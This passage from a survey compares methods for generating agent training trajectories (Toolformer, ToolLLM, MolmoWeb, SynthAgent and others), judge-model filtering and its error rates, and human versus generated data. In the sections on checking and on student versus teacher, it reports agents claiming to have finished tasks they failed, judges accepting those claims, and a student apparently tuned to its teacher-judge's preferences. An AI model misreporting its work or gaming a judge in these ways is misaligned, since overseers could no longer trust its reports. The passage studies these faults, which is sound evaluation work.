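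In a generated trajectory, a model or a script chooses the actions. A model whose output trains another model is called a teacher model. The methods below differ mainly in which parts still come from people or working software, and those parts determine which of the four integrity checks a record can pass.

### Toolformer's calls inside ordinary text

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed no tasks. They took ordinary web text and had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert calls to five tools. These answered factual questions, searched Wikipedia, did arithmetic, gave the current date and translated phrases into English. The procedure has four steps:

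1. The model reads a text, along with a few human-written examples of calls, and picks the places where it would be most likely to start a call.
2. It writes several candidate calls for each place.
3. A program executes every call and stores the reply.
4. A filter keeps a call only if the reply makes the next few words easier to predict.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the tokens of the text and i the position of the call. If the model sees some extra text z before the passage, its weighted loss from that position onwards is

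L(z) = − Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n.

The weights w add up to 1 and fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. After that they are zero, so only five tokens count. The filter keeps a call if

min(L(nothing), L(call without reply)) − L(call with reply) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The comparison with "call without reply" matters because a question can give away part of the answer in its own wording. The call earns credit only for what the reply adds.

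One of the texts gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, the model inserted the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?", and the question-answering system returned "6,853 km". The call scored 2.08, which means the answer made the next five tokens about eight times as probable on average (e^2.08 ≈ 8). In another text, which mentions "the last time I was with him", the model inserted the question "Who was last time I was with?", and the system returned "The Last Time", for a score of −1.23.

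The filter can let irrelevant results through. A headline about a "fast train to success" led to a Wikipedia search that returned the chart history of a 1971 single. This result scored 0.92, above a threshold of 0.5. Schick and colleagues think a little of this noise may help by teaching the model not to rely on every result.

Schick and colleagues avoided human annotation because it is costly and because people and models may find different tool calls useful. Their filter directly measures how useful a call is to the model, but the method yields few examples for some tools. With a threshold of 1, it produced 60,974 examples for Wikipedia search but only 994 for the calculator. Even at a looser threshold, they had to process more than a million documents to get a few thousand calculator calls.

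People wrote both Toolformer's example calls and the answers, because its filter works only if the original text already contains the answer, such as "6,853 kilometers". Toolformer therefore learns to look up things that somebody has already written down. It also samples every call independently, so its data contains no sequence in which one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, and it can't learn multi-step tasks such as booking a table.

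### ToolLLM's tasks for 16,000 APIs

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) produced such sequences by having ChatGPT write tasks and then solve them with real APIs. They started with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept 16,464 after discarding those that failed, responded slowly or returned error messages.

The pipeline chose the tools before the task. It gave ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs and three example requests from an expert-written pool, and instructed it to write ten new requests that those APIs could satisfy. For requests involving several tools, the pipeline picked two to five from the same category or collection, because a random selection rarely suits any natural request. It produced 197,479 requests, 56% of which involved more than one tool.

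The prompt gives an example using a basketball news service, a collection of cat facts and a hotel search. In a suitable request, a user wants to name a new cat after Kobe and hold a party for it, and asks for cat facts and NBA news as inspiration, and for a hotel in downtown Houston.

In ToolLLM, ChatGPT works on a request by writing a thought, the name of an API and its inputs. A program calls the API and returns the real response, and the cycle repeats until ChatGPT gives a final answer or gives up. If a hotel search rejects "Houston" because it needs a location code, an agent that can only move forward may repeat the failed call. In ToolLLM, ChatGPT can abandon that branch, and the program then goes back to an earlier step and prompts ChatGPT for a different action, such as looking up the code first.

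This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Qin and colleagues preferred it to exploring all branches side by side because each request needs only one solution and every extra call to ChatGPT costs money. ChatGPT solved 126,486 of the requests, or 64%, and the dataset contains 469,585 real API calls.

Qin and colleagues wanted a method that needed little human supervision and could easily take in new APIs. Experts wrote only 12 example requests for single tools and 36 for several, along with a few examples of how to shorten long responses. Most of the human work went into the API documentation, which developers had written for other programmers.

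A real server answered each call, which is good evidence that the calls were executed. The recorded responses are slightly less reliable, because ChatGPT chose which fields to drop from long ones and the program truncated any that still exceeded 1,024 tokens. Some other datasets of the time, such as ToolAlpaca, were built without calling real APIs and used invented replies as training data.

### MolmoWeb's single agent

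Browsing data is harder to generate because every action changes the page. The most direct method is to give a strong model a written task, let it work on the live website and keep the sessions that succeed. Gupta and colleagues produced most of MolmoWeb's generated data this way. Generated trajectories made up 57% of the model's training mixture and human ones 23%. The rest were exercises in reading screenshots.

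The main teacher model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, received the task, its past actions and the page's accessibility tree at each step, but no screenshots. The tree gives every interactive element an identifier. For example, if the task is to find coffee available for pickup and the tree lists a "Pickup" checkbox as element 57, Gemini responds with a click on 57. A program looks up the element's position and stores the click as screen coordinates on a scale from 0 to 100, such as (31.25, 48.10), together with a screenshot. MolmoWeb then learns to predict the coordinates from the screenshot.

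A teacher that reads text can thus train a student that reads images. But the two then have different information, whereas OpenAI tried to give WebGPT's demonstrators and model the same information. If the tree labels a button "Filter by store" and the screen shows only a small icon, the teacher's click may depend on something the student cannot see.

Gupta and colleagues kept the finished sessions that a judge model rated as successful, which left 70,000 trajectories averaging 11.4 steps.

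People wrote some of the tasks as templates, mainly for websites in the WebVoyager benchmark, and models wrote others. One program combined five intentions, such as buying or looking something up, with 13 subject areas, four levels of difficulty and four levels of ambiguity, then prompted GPT-4o to write tasks for each of the 1,040 combinations. Another prompted a model with examples of benchmark tasks to write similar ones that were not just paraphrases. Much of the training data therefore resembles the tests on which Gupta and colleagues later evaluated MolmoWeb, perhaps more closely than it resembles what users would ask for.

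### MolmoWeb's planner, operator and verifier

Three models together generated another 35,000 trajectories. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, set one subgoal at a time. The operator, the same kind of Gemini agent as before, took one browser action at a time to reach it. After each action, the verifier, GPT-4o, examined up to five recent screenshots and decided whether the subgoal was complete. If it was, or if five steps had passed without success, the planner set a new one.

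For the coffee task, the planner might begin with "search for coffee". Once the verifier detects a page of results, the planner can issue "show only products available for pickup". If the website has no such filter, the planner gets this feedback after at most five steps and can try something else, such as opening a product to check whether the local branch has it.

The multi-agent team completed 78.5% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 74.4% for the single agent. It also costs more to run. Each step involves both the operator and the verifier, so an average trajectory of 12.5 steps takes at least 25 model calls, about twice as many as the single agent needs. Letting the single agent take up to 100 steps instead of 30 raised its score from 74.4% to 85.6%, so extra steps may have been a better use of computation than extra roles, at least for the success rate. Gupta and colleagues also hoped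 that the team would write better thoughts, which the success rate doesn't measure.

### MolmoWeb's scripted walks

Gupta and colleagues produced a further 16,000 trajectories in which no model chose the actions. They first built a map of each of 500 popular websites. A program extracted the links from the homepage, a language model selected a varied set, and the program opened those pages and repeated the process to a depth of four. Each route from the homepage to the end of a branch became a plan.

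A script then followed the plan in a browser. On each page, it found the next link in the accessibility tree, scrolled until the link was visible and clicked it. If the script couldn't reach a page, it ended the trajectory at the last page it reached. Finally, a language model wrote an instruction to match the route. For a route from a museum's homepage through "Visit" and "Getting here" to "Parking", the instruction could be "Find out where to park at the museum".

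These walks are inexpensive to generate because the script needs no model while it acts. Their outcome check is also unusually reliable, because the program compares the address in the browser with the target address and needs no judge. But the walks teach only navigation. A route has at most four link clicks, while the average trajectory has 9.5 steps, so most of the other steps are presumably scrolls, and none of the walks involves filling in a form. The walks received only 2% of the weight in training.

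As a by-product, the generated sessions yielded more than 7 million exercises in locating elements on a screen. The program had an accessibility tree for every screenshot, so it could turn each clickable element into an exercise, with a description as the question and a point on the screen as the answer.

### Tasks from 200,000 websites

The largest part of MolmoWeb's generated data covers about 1,300 websites. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of different websites matters more than the number of trajectories, and that human datasets and earlier pipelines repeatedly use the same few sites. The researchers took addresses from Common Crawl, a public snapshot of the web, and removed dead links, nearly empty pages, sensitive sites and sites that appear in benchmarks. Their system then opened the remaining pages in up to 300 browsers at once.

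In BrowserForge, a proposer model reads each page, suggests three tasks and selects the one that looks most feasible. On a garden centre's website, it might suggest finding the Sunday opening hours or listing plants that grow in shade. A solver model then attempts the selected task on the live page. The proposer's prompt rules out payment, registration and logging in, so BrowserForge, like much of the human data, lacks tasks that require these steps.

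Before filtering, Tang and colleagues had 203,238 trajectories, each from a different website. They removed sessions that never finished properly and those that a judge model rejected, which left about 30% of the steps. They drew 200,000 of the remaining steps for training and had another model rewrite the reasoning in a uniform style. At the average of 8.8 steps per trajectory, the training set is equivalent to about 23,000 trajectories, or a ninth of the original number.

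### Acting first and writing the instruction afterwards

A task that a model generates from a single page can easily require something the website doesn't offer. Several pipelines reduce this risk by letting the agent explore the website before the final instruction is written. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) describes two of these pipelines and their weaknesses.

OS-Genesis explores an interface at random. A model views the screen before and after one action and writes a larger task that could include that action. An agent then attempts the task. Because the model sees only one action, the task may mention a product or setting that doesn't exist.

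Explorer begins with a vague goal on the homepage and makes it more specific at every step, based on what the agent finds. The goal can drift along the way, leaving early steps that don't serve the final instruction. For example, an agent might set out to look at kitchen equipment, open the page for kettles, move on to toasters and end with the instruction "Find the cheapest toaster". A student model that clones this trajectory learns to open the kettle page when asked to find a toaster.

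NNetNav also explores without a fixed task. A model describes what the agent has done so far, and NNetNav uses this description both to cut off unpromising exploration and as the instruction.

SynthAgent is designed to combine the advantages of these methods. A model groups the elements on a page by function, such as search or account settings, and the agent tries up to two from each group. This prevents the agent from using all its exploration on a page with 50 product links. A model then writes a task based on each change it observes, and the agent attempts it. The task changes only if there is a conflict, for example because an item doesn't exist, a necessary detail is missing or the agent is stuck. If the task is to find a blue kettle and the shop sells only black ones, the new task might be to find a black kettle.

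Afterwards, a model reviews the whole session and can delete steps, swap two steps or discard the trajectory. It deleted steps in 39.3% of cases and changed their order in 1.7%. These edits remove the visit to the kettle page from the toaster task, but nobody runs the edited version, so it may show a sequence that never took place. If the model deletes a necessary scroll, the next screenshot shows a part of the page that no recorded action leads to.

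SynthAgent is meant to adapt an agent to a particular new website, and the case for avoiding human demonstrators is strongest for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues note that paying people to invent and demonstrate tasks on every new site would be expensive. GPT-4.1 does all the exploring, writing and editing instead, so no one writes tasks or records sessions.

### Replaying tutorials

Tutorials describe a realistic task and the steps to complete it. AgentTrek collects them from the web, turns each one into a task description with instructions, and has an agent follow the instructions on a live website. A model then checks the result. Given a guide to changing the language of an online account, the agent would open the settings, choose the language menu, select French and save. If the menu has moved since the guide was written, the agent has to find it, and the checking model should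 reject the attempt if the agent fails.

Synatra also starts from guides such as those on wikiHow, but it never visits the websites they describe. A model writes both the actions and the pages on which they supposedly take place. An outdated guide causes no visible failure, because the model can invent a page that still has the menu the guide describes. Unlike AgentTrek's data, Synatra's cannot pass the execution and observation checks.

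Both methods are appealing because they use existing tutorials instead of new recordings, which are slow and expensive to make. They still rely on human work, but the tutorial writers did it for other readers, and the dataset's developers pay nothing for it. Coverage depends on the writers' interests, so popular programs have many guides, while an internal booking system may have none.

### Branching from a verified session

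A small amount of human checking can also support a larger set of generated sessions. In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 168 desktop tasks and had strong agents complete them. People then checked whether each session had reached its goal without detours or harmful side effects, and kept the shortest valid one as a seed.

For each seed session, GPT-5.1 identified three to five points where the screen made new actions possible, and proposed other tasks that could start there. For example, if a session opened the Downloads folder and selected report.pdf, one new task could be to attach the file to an email, and another to rename it. The program then restored the desktop to the same state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the new task, and another model checked the result.

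If Claude makes a mistake, the pipeline can change the task to match what Claude did. For example, when the task asks for font size 20 and Claude picks 19, a model can change the request to 19. Mind2Web's reviewers did much the same when they rewrote a sixth of their task descriptions. Rewriting the task is legitimate for behaviour cloning because the click on 19 is correct for the new instruction.

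The 168 seeds led to 1,777 successful trajectories, an average of more than ten per seed, with a mean length of 17 steps. Wei and colleagues chose this approach because human recording is too laborious to cover every combination of programs, settings and goals, and a model exploring freely tends to produce very short tasks or wander aimlessly.

### Simulated pages

All the methods so far except Synatra and ToolAlpaca use working software, which can be slow and unpredictable. A website may block the agent or change suddenly, and some actions cannot be undone. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the website with a world model, a language model that receives a page and an action and writes the next page. The model reads and writes pages as accessibility trees.

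Because every page is only text, the agent can return to any earlier point and try something else. WebSynthesis uses this freedom for a Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising actions without ignoring the others. The agent proposes at least three actions, the world model writes the resulting pages, and a third model scores how far each one has advanced the task. The search then continues from the action with the highest value of

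U = v + ε √(ln N / n),

where v is the action's average score, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the page before it, and ε a constant that controls how adventurous the search is.

Suppose the task is to find a bus stop near a university. The search has visited the map page ten times. It has typed the university's name eight times, with an average score of 0.8, and tried the "Transit" button twice, with an average of 0.6. If ε is 0.5, typing the name has a value of 1.07 and the button has a value of 1.14. The search tries the button next, despite its lower average, because an average from only two attempts is less certain.

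The finished tree provides two kinds of training data. Paths with high scores become ordinary trajectories. The program also extracts paths on which the agent made a mistake and went back, so the student sees examples of recovery, which flawless human demonstrations lack. Gao and colleagues trained on about 4,000 synthetic trajectories in total. They avoided human recording because it is laborious and hard to keep current as websites change, and avoided live websites because a single trajectory can take hundreds of paid model queries.

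A simulated environment can also respond to an agent while it learns. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a reinforcement learning system in which a model predicts the next state and the reward after each of the agent's actions. If the agent adds a shirt to the cart without choosing a size, the model may reason that a shop would refuse and return an error message with no reward. The agent receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a successful task.

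DreamGym describes each page in a short text, such as a list of products, and leaves out the underlying code. Chen and colleagues argue that training doesn't need a perfect copy of the web, as long as the simulated experience is varied and actions have sensible consequences. The model retrieves similar sessions from a store of past experience to keep its predictions plausible. It also generates variations on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because the agent learns most from those.

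Recorded sessions are still necessary. DreamGym's simulator learned from public trajectories of agents on real benchmark environments, and its task generator starts from existing tasks. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid further human work mainly because someone with expertise often has to check whether a new task is possible on a real website, whereas in the simulator the model determines what is possible.

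### Generated screenshots

*AutoGUIWorld*, which produced the scientific-software training data described earlier, extends simulation to images. A planner writes a task, a full list of actions, and the change each action should cause on the screen. An image generator then edits the current screenshot to show that change, and the edited screenshot becomes the next observation.

If the task is to save a drawing under a new name, the first picture might show a design program with a half-finished part. After a click on "Save as", the image generator has to add a dialog box without changing the drawing behind it. The generator doesn't supply coordinates, so another model locates the "Save" button in the picture. The planner and the image generator repeat this until the list of actions is complete, and a quality check removes steps where the picture doesn't fit the action.

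The stated motive is as much to avoid running software as to avoid hiring people. Specialist programs may need licences, accounts and complicated installation, even if a model can operate them. The dataset contains 79,266 steps, 44% in the Chrome browser and the rest on three desktop systems. No program executed the actions or returned the screens, so the data fails the execution and observation checks completely and depends on how accurately the models reproduce the behaviour of real software.

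### Sizes and prices

The table compares datasets of browsing and desktop trajectories. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Dataset | Trajectories | Average steps | Websites | Price per trajectory | Limits of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | 10,398 | – | 127 | – | – |
| Explorer | 94,000 | 7.7 | 49,000 | $0.22 in a later re-run | API fees only; most attempts in the re-run failed |
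| Fara | 145,000 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| SynthAgent | up to 2,500 | 7.5 | 5 | $0.13 | API fees only |
| ANCHOR | 1,777 | 17.2 | desktop | $0.47 | May omit the human check of the seeds |
| AutoWebWorld | 11,600 | 21.9 | 29 | $0.04 | Artificial websites, so no work on live ones |
| MolmoWeb, generated part | 126,500 | 11.5 | about 1,300 in the largest part | – | – |
| BrowserForge | 203,238 before filtering | 8.8 | about 200,000 | – | – |

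The earlier projects listed in *AgentSynth* cost $0.27 to $0.60 per trajectory, and an AgentNet demonstration cost $1.45. Most of these prices are for small quantities of model output and rise or fall with the teacher model's API fees.

Explorer's $0.22 should be read with caution because it comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the pipeline with GPT-4.1 to compare it with SynthAgent. They ran it on websites that require logging in, which the original avoided. In their version, 68.3% of the trajectories ran out of steps and 30.5% completed the task. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost $0.22 / 0.305, or about $0.72. SynthAgent's completion rate was 96.5% after editing, so the same adjustment barely changes its cost. The acceptance rate can therefore matter more than the price of an attempt, as it does for human recordings.

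Even a little human work can raise a low price substantially. If checking each of ANCHOR's 168 seeds took 15 minutes at $20 an hour, the checks would cost $840 in total. That would add $0.47 to the cost of each of the 1,777 trajectories, as much as the published price. The added cost per trajectory would fall if the same seeds produced more branches.

None of the prices in the table includes the cost of training the teacher. Toolformer's model served as its own teacher, but most later pipelines depend on models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Even MolmoWeb, whose developers avoided copying commercial agents that work from screenshots, used Gemini and GPT-4o. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the companies behind the most capable agents don't disclose their training data. The origin check can show that an action came from Gemini, but not whether Gemini learned it from a person. If those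 companies paid for human demonstrations, pipelines described as needing no annotators still rely on human work, and their developers pay for it only through API fees.

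## How generated data is checked, and what gets through

When a real browser or server carries out a model's actions, the trajectory passes the execution and observation checks as easily as a human session does. The outcome check is harder to pass, because teacher models often fail a task but report that they have finished it.

### Invented tool replies

When a language model stands in for a tool, its replies look right but may be false. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, used such a model to write imaginary histories of how programmers had built about 300,000 existing software projects. The model produced both the agents' tool calls and the tools' replies. Invented replies are easy to produce but unreliable, so the researchers replaced the parts they could check. For example, when an agent in one of these histories reads a file, the record contains the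 file's real contents.

One of their printed examples shows the kind of apparent mismatch this can leave in the data. An agent writes a file containing "from operations import add", which is 26 characters, and the tool reports writing 89 bytes. The code may have been shortened for print, since the agent had also planned to add two numbers and display the result. No log exists to confirm this, because no program wrote the file during the session.

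Zeng and colleagues leave tool replies out of the training loss, so the student model does not learn to write them, but it still takes them as input and learns to act on them. Their projects at least had real files to copy from, whereas an invented booking confirmation has no original to check it against.

### Three ways to check the outcome

The most exact method is to run code that inspects the final state, for instance by opening a saved file and reading its contents. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared this method with a judge model on 120 desktop tasks. The code agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge model did so on 95. Code can catch a result that looks right on the screen but is slightly wrong. But someone has to write a program for each task, and it tests only what its author thought to check. Developers also usually can't inspect the database behind a live shop, so the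 method suits software they run themselves.

A cheaper method is to match the session against a known route or answer. MolmoWeb does this for its scripted walks by comparing the browser's address with the target address. A match proves that the script reached the page, but not that the page satisfies the instruction, which a model wrote afterwards. If the instruction is to find the price of parking and the page gives only directions, the address still matches.

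Matching can also reject good work. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts review 1,302 sessions by web agents. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The benchmark accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence. The benchmarks' official checks, which mix matching and code, recognised only 55.9% of the sessions that experts considered successful. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases from broken tasks, which no agent could complete. Strict checks are acceptable for training data because a wrongly rejected success only requires one more attempt, while an accepted failure teaches the student model wrong actions.

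Judge models are the most flexible option. They need no program or answer key and can assess any recording, including one from a website that has since changed. Their main fault is that they treat the agent's own account as true. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal.

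*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 sessions that people had labelled. In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as change when the same judge runs twice. On 284 particularly hard sessions, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, the same score it would have got by rejecting every session.

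Adding judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, cost about $100 for the whole set, or 10 cents a session, while a complete generated trajectory can cost as little as 4 cents. Sun and colleagues' human annotation took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes a session, which would cost almost $16 a session at $20 an hour.

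### How many failures a judge lets through

Let s be the teacher's success rate, a the share of successes the judge accepts and b the share of failures it accepts. The share of failures among the trajectories it keeps is

(1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose the teacher succeeds half the time, and the judge accepts 85% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge keeps 425 successes and 100 failures, so 19% of the kept trajectories are failures.

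Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured these rates on 106 sessions in which Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, attempted Online-Mind2Web tasks. They compared three judges:

- The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer.
- WebJudge, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced with Online-Mind2Web, first lists the task's key requirements. It then selects the relevant screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer.
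- The Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' own design, writes its criteria before it sees the session and looks for screenshots that bear on each one.

The table adds two judges from Sun and colleagues' test. The last two columns apply the formula to teachers that succeed in 50% and 20% of attempts.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among kept, 50% teacher | Failures among kept, 20% teacher |
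|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 85% | 20% | 19% | 48% |
| WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | 88% | 60% | 41% | 73% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 88% | 40% | 31% | 65% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 69% | 8% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-4o in OSReward | 97% | 31% | 24% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OSReward | 91% | 11% | 11% | 33% |

The rates for successes in the first three measured rows are rough, because fewer than 20 of the 106 sessions seem to have succeeded. On a second set of 140 sessions, the same three judges accepted 45%, 22% and 1% of failures. A judge's error rates depend on its design as well as the underlying model. When Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2, it accepted only 10% of failures in the second set but rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%.

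Xue and colleagues' own results for WebJudge sound better, since it agreed with people on about 85% of sessions, but overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge's errors were accepted failures or rejected successes. The share of failures among accepted sessions also depends as much on the teacher's success rate as on the judge's accuracy. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested was right about more than 70% of the sessions it accepted. Judging by its published scores, their best judge accepted only about 13% of failed attempts, but about three quarters of all attempts had failed, so failures made up 30% of the sessions it accepted. If the teacher had succeeded half the time, failures would have made up about 13% of the sessions the same judge accepted.

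Gupta and colleagues filtered MolmoWeb's generated trajectories with the WebVoyager judge, which later also scored the finished model on some benchmarks. If half of Gemini's attempts succeeded and the judge made the errors in the table, about 28,000 of the 70,000 single-agent trajectories would be failures. If 80% succeeded, about 10,000 would be. These are only estimates, because Gemini is a much stronger agent than Fara-7B and may fail in different ways. A failed trajectory can also contain many good steps, as in the session that left the cereal in the cart, where everything except the payment was done correctly.

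In the one direct audit of data that passed a filter, Wei and colleagues had people check 100 of ANCHOR's accepted trajectories without seeing the judge's verdict. These reviewers disagreed with the judge on 13, mostly borderline cases. Human verdicts aren't perfect either. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

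### What filtering does to the mixture

Keeping only successful trajectories skews the data towards easy tasks, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Xue and colleagues found that agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard ones. If a teacher with an 80% success rate on easy tasks showed the same drops and attempted equal numbers of each kind, about half of its successful trajectories would come from easy tasks and about a fifth from hard ones.

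An imperfect judge adds a second distortion. With the invented judge from the table, 6% of the kept easy trajectories would be failures, compared with 32% of the kept hard ones. The student would train on few examples of the tasks it most needs to learn, and those examples would be the least reliable.

Filtering out failed sessions probably also makes the average session in the dataset shorter, since several agents in Xue and colleagues' tests took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones. A developer can also discard every session on which several judges disagree, as Sun and colleagues did when they built a training set for judges. This gives cleaner labels but presumably removes many of the difficult cases.

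Some of the bias is present before any filtering. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the traces from random exploration consist of trivial actions, such as opening a menu or going back. Actions whose meaning depends on context, such as tapping one of two identical plus signs that do different things, are rare.

The student also copies the teacher's patterns, including harmless ones that no judge would reject. In MolmoWeb's generated trajectories, every scroll moves the page by the full height of the window, while people scroll by varying amounts and sometimes scroll a single panel within the page. Gupta and colleagues found that a model trained only on the human sessions scrolled both whole pages and single panels. A model trained on both sources almost always scrolled the whole page, even when the task required scrolling a panel.

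### Repairing instructions and trajectories

Many faults arise because the instruction doesn't match the actions. "Add a clock", for instance, is a poor description of a session that added a clock for Tokyo to the home screen. HATS tests for this by replaying the instruction. A model writes an instruction for a recorded sequence of actions A, and an agent then follows that instruction from the same starting point, which produces a sequence B. The score is

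R = (actions in A that B reproduces) / (all actions in A).

If A has ten actions and B reproduces four of them, R is 0.4. If R is below 0.7, a model adds the missing details to the instruction and the agent tries again. If R stays too low, the pipeline discards the trajectory.

Shao and colleagues used a subset of AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, to measure the effect of repairing instructions. Without repair, R averaged 0.26 and the student completed 16.0% of the tasks. Both figures fell slightly after the first round of repair, but after three rounds R averaged 0.40 and the student completed 23.1%. An average R of 0.40 is still well below 0.7, which suggests that many instructions never became good descriptions.

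SynthAgent repairs the task during the session and edits the trajectory afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested both steps by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and running it on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites.

| Training data | Trajectories that completed their task | Student's success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.8% |
| Neither repair | – | 15.9% |
| Edited trajectories only | 47.4% | 15.9% |
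| Repaired tasks only | 73.8% | 16.8% |
| Both | 96.5% | 20.8% |

Each repair achieved little alone, because editing can't make an impossible task possible, and changing a task midway leaves steps that need editing out. Judging by the percentages, the test had 226 tasks, so the full method beat the version without either repair by only 11 tasks. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the tasks were completed, although it had produced the trajectories.

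Training on unrepaired data can make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on trajectories from their rebuilt version of Explorer, its success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.4%. Most of those trajectories had ended because the agent ran out of steps.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model trained to copy every session its teacher generates generally can't outperform the teacher, except by averaging out random mistakes. This limit is a common objection to generated data, but it applies less directly when the sessions are filtered, because the student then copies only those that pass.

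Suppose a clinic's website has two links that could lead to the booking form, and the teacher picks the right one half the time. A student that clones every session will also pick it half the time. After filtering with the invented judge, 81% of the remaining sessions use the right link. The student will then pick it 81% of the time if it samples in proportion to the data, or every time if it always takes its most probable action.

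The same process can also make the student worse. If the teacher finds the right link in fewer than about one in five attempts, the accepted failures outnumber the accepted successes, and the wrong link becomes the student's most likely choice. If the teacher never finds it, the filter has no correct sessions to keep.

In practice, students have come close to their teachers more often than they have clearly passed them. On WebArena, SynthAgent's student completed 20.8% of tasks and GPT-4.1, its teacher, 25.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, the result depended on the judge:

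| Judge | GPT-4.1 (teacher) | SynthAgent's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| WebJudge | 27.0% | 23.3% |

The student model won only when GPT-4.1, its teacher, was also the judge. It may have learned to present its work in a way that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

HATS gives slightly better evidence. Its data came from a search for unusual actions, and GPT-4o wrote the instructions. Two of the three student models trained on it scored higher than GPT-4o on three WebArena websites (24.9% and 23.3% against 22.8%). But on AndroidWorld, the best student models reached 24.4%, while GPT-4o scored 45.2%.

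Repeated attempts can also close the gap. With a limit of 100 steps, MolmoWeb's larger model scored 7 to 14 points below its Gemini teacher on four benchmarks. But when Gupta and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, the model's WebVoyager score rose from 78.2% to 94.7%, above the 85.6% that Gemini scored with one attempt. A fair comparison would also give Gemini four attempts. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a failure. If a judge accepts 45% of failures and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of four failed attempts 91% of the time (1 − 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.91).

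Reinforcement learning goes further, because the student tries its own actions and the reward depends on the result. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games of Go, then used reinforcement learning and search to beat the world's best players. But the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, whereas a browser agent that learns from a lenient judge could get higher rewards just by claiming success more convincingly. So the objection doesn't hold in general, but a student needs an accurate check to get far beyond its teacher.

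### Restrictions on training from another company's model

Checking where generated data came from is also a legal matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have for years had terms of service that restrict using their models' output to develop competing models. The meaning of "competing" is debatable. A university lab that adapts a small model to five test websites hardly competes with OpenAI, but a company that sells a browser agent trained on the same trajectories might.

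The best-known disputes involve Chinese developers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, including tool use.

An openly released dataset can contain output from several restricted models. Sun and colleagues' training set for judges includes sessions by Claude, Gemini and GPT models, along with written reasoning from the judges that assessed them. An open licence from the dataset's creators doesn't necessarily override the terms they accepted when they used those models. Datasets of human demonstrations can have the same problem. In AgentNet, for example, Claude wrote the reasoning traces. A company that wants to train a commercial agent therefore needs to know which model, if any, produced each action,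 reasoning trace and verdict.

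## Experiments that compare human and generated demonstrations

Generated trajectories contain failures that judges miss and habits that student models copy, but human sessions also have faults. To find out which source trains the better agent, Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 browsing sessions from people and 2,700 from their Gemini agent, using the same task instructions, and trained the same model on each set.

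They also ran a larger experiment without matched instructions, using 28,000 human trajectories, 106,000 generated ones, or both. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed on live websites in 2026. DeepShop is a benchmark of shopping tasks.

| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, matched instructions | 2,700 | 35.4 | 9.0 | 19.8 |
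| Generated, matched instructions | 2,700 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| Human | 28,000 | 27.8 | 13.2 | – |
| Generated | 106,000 | 67.8 | 22.0 | – |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5 | 21.4 | – |

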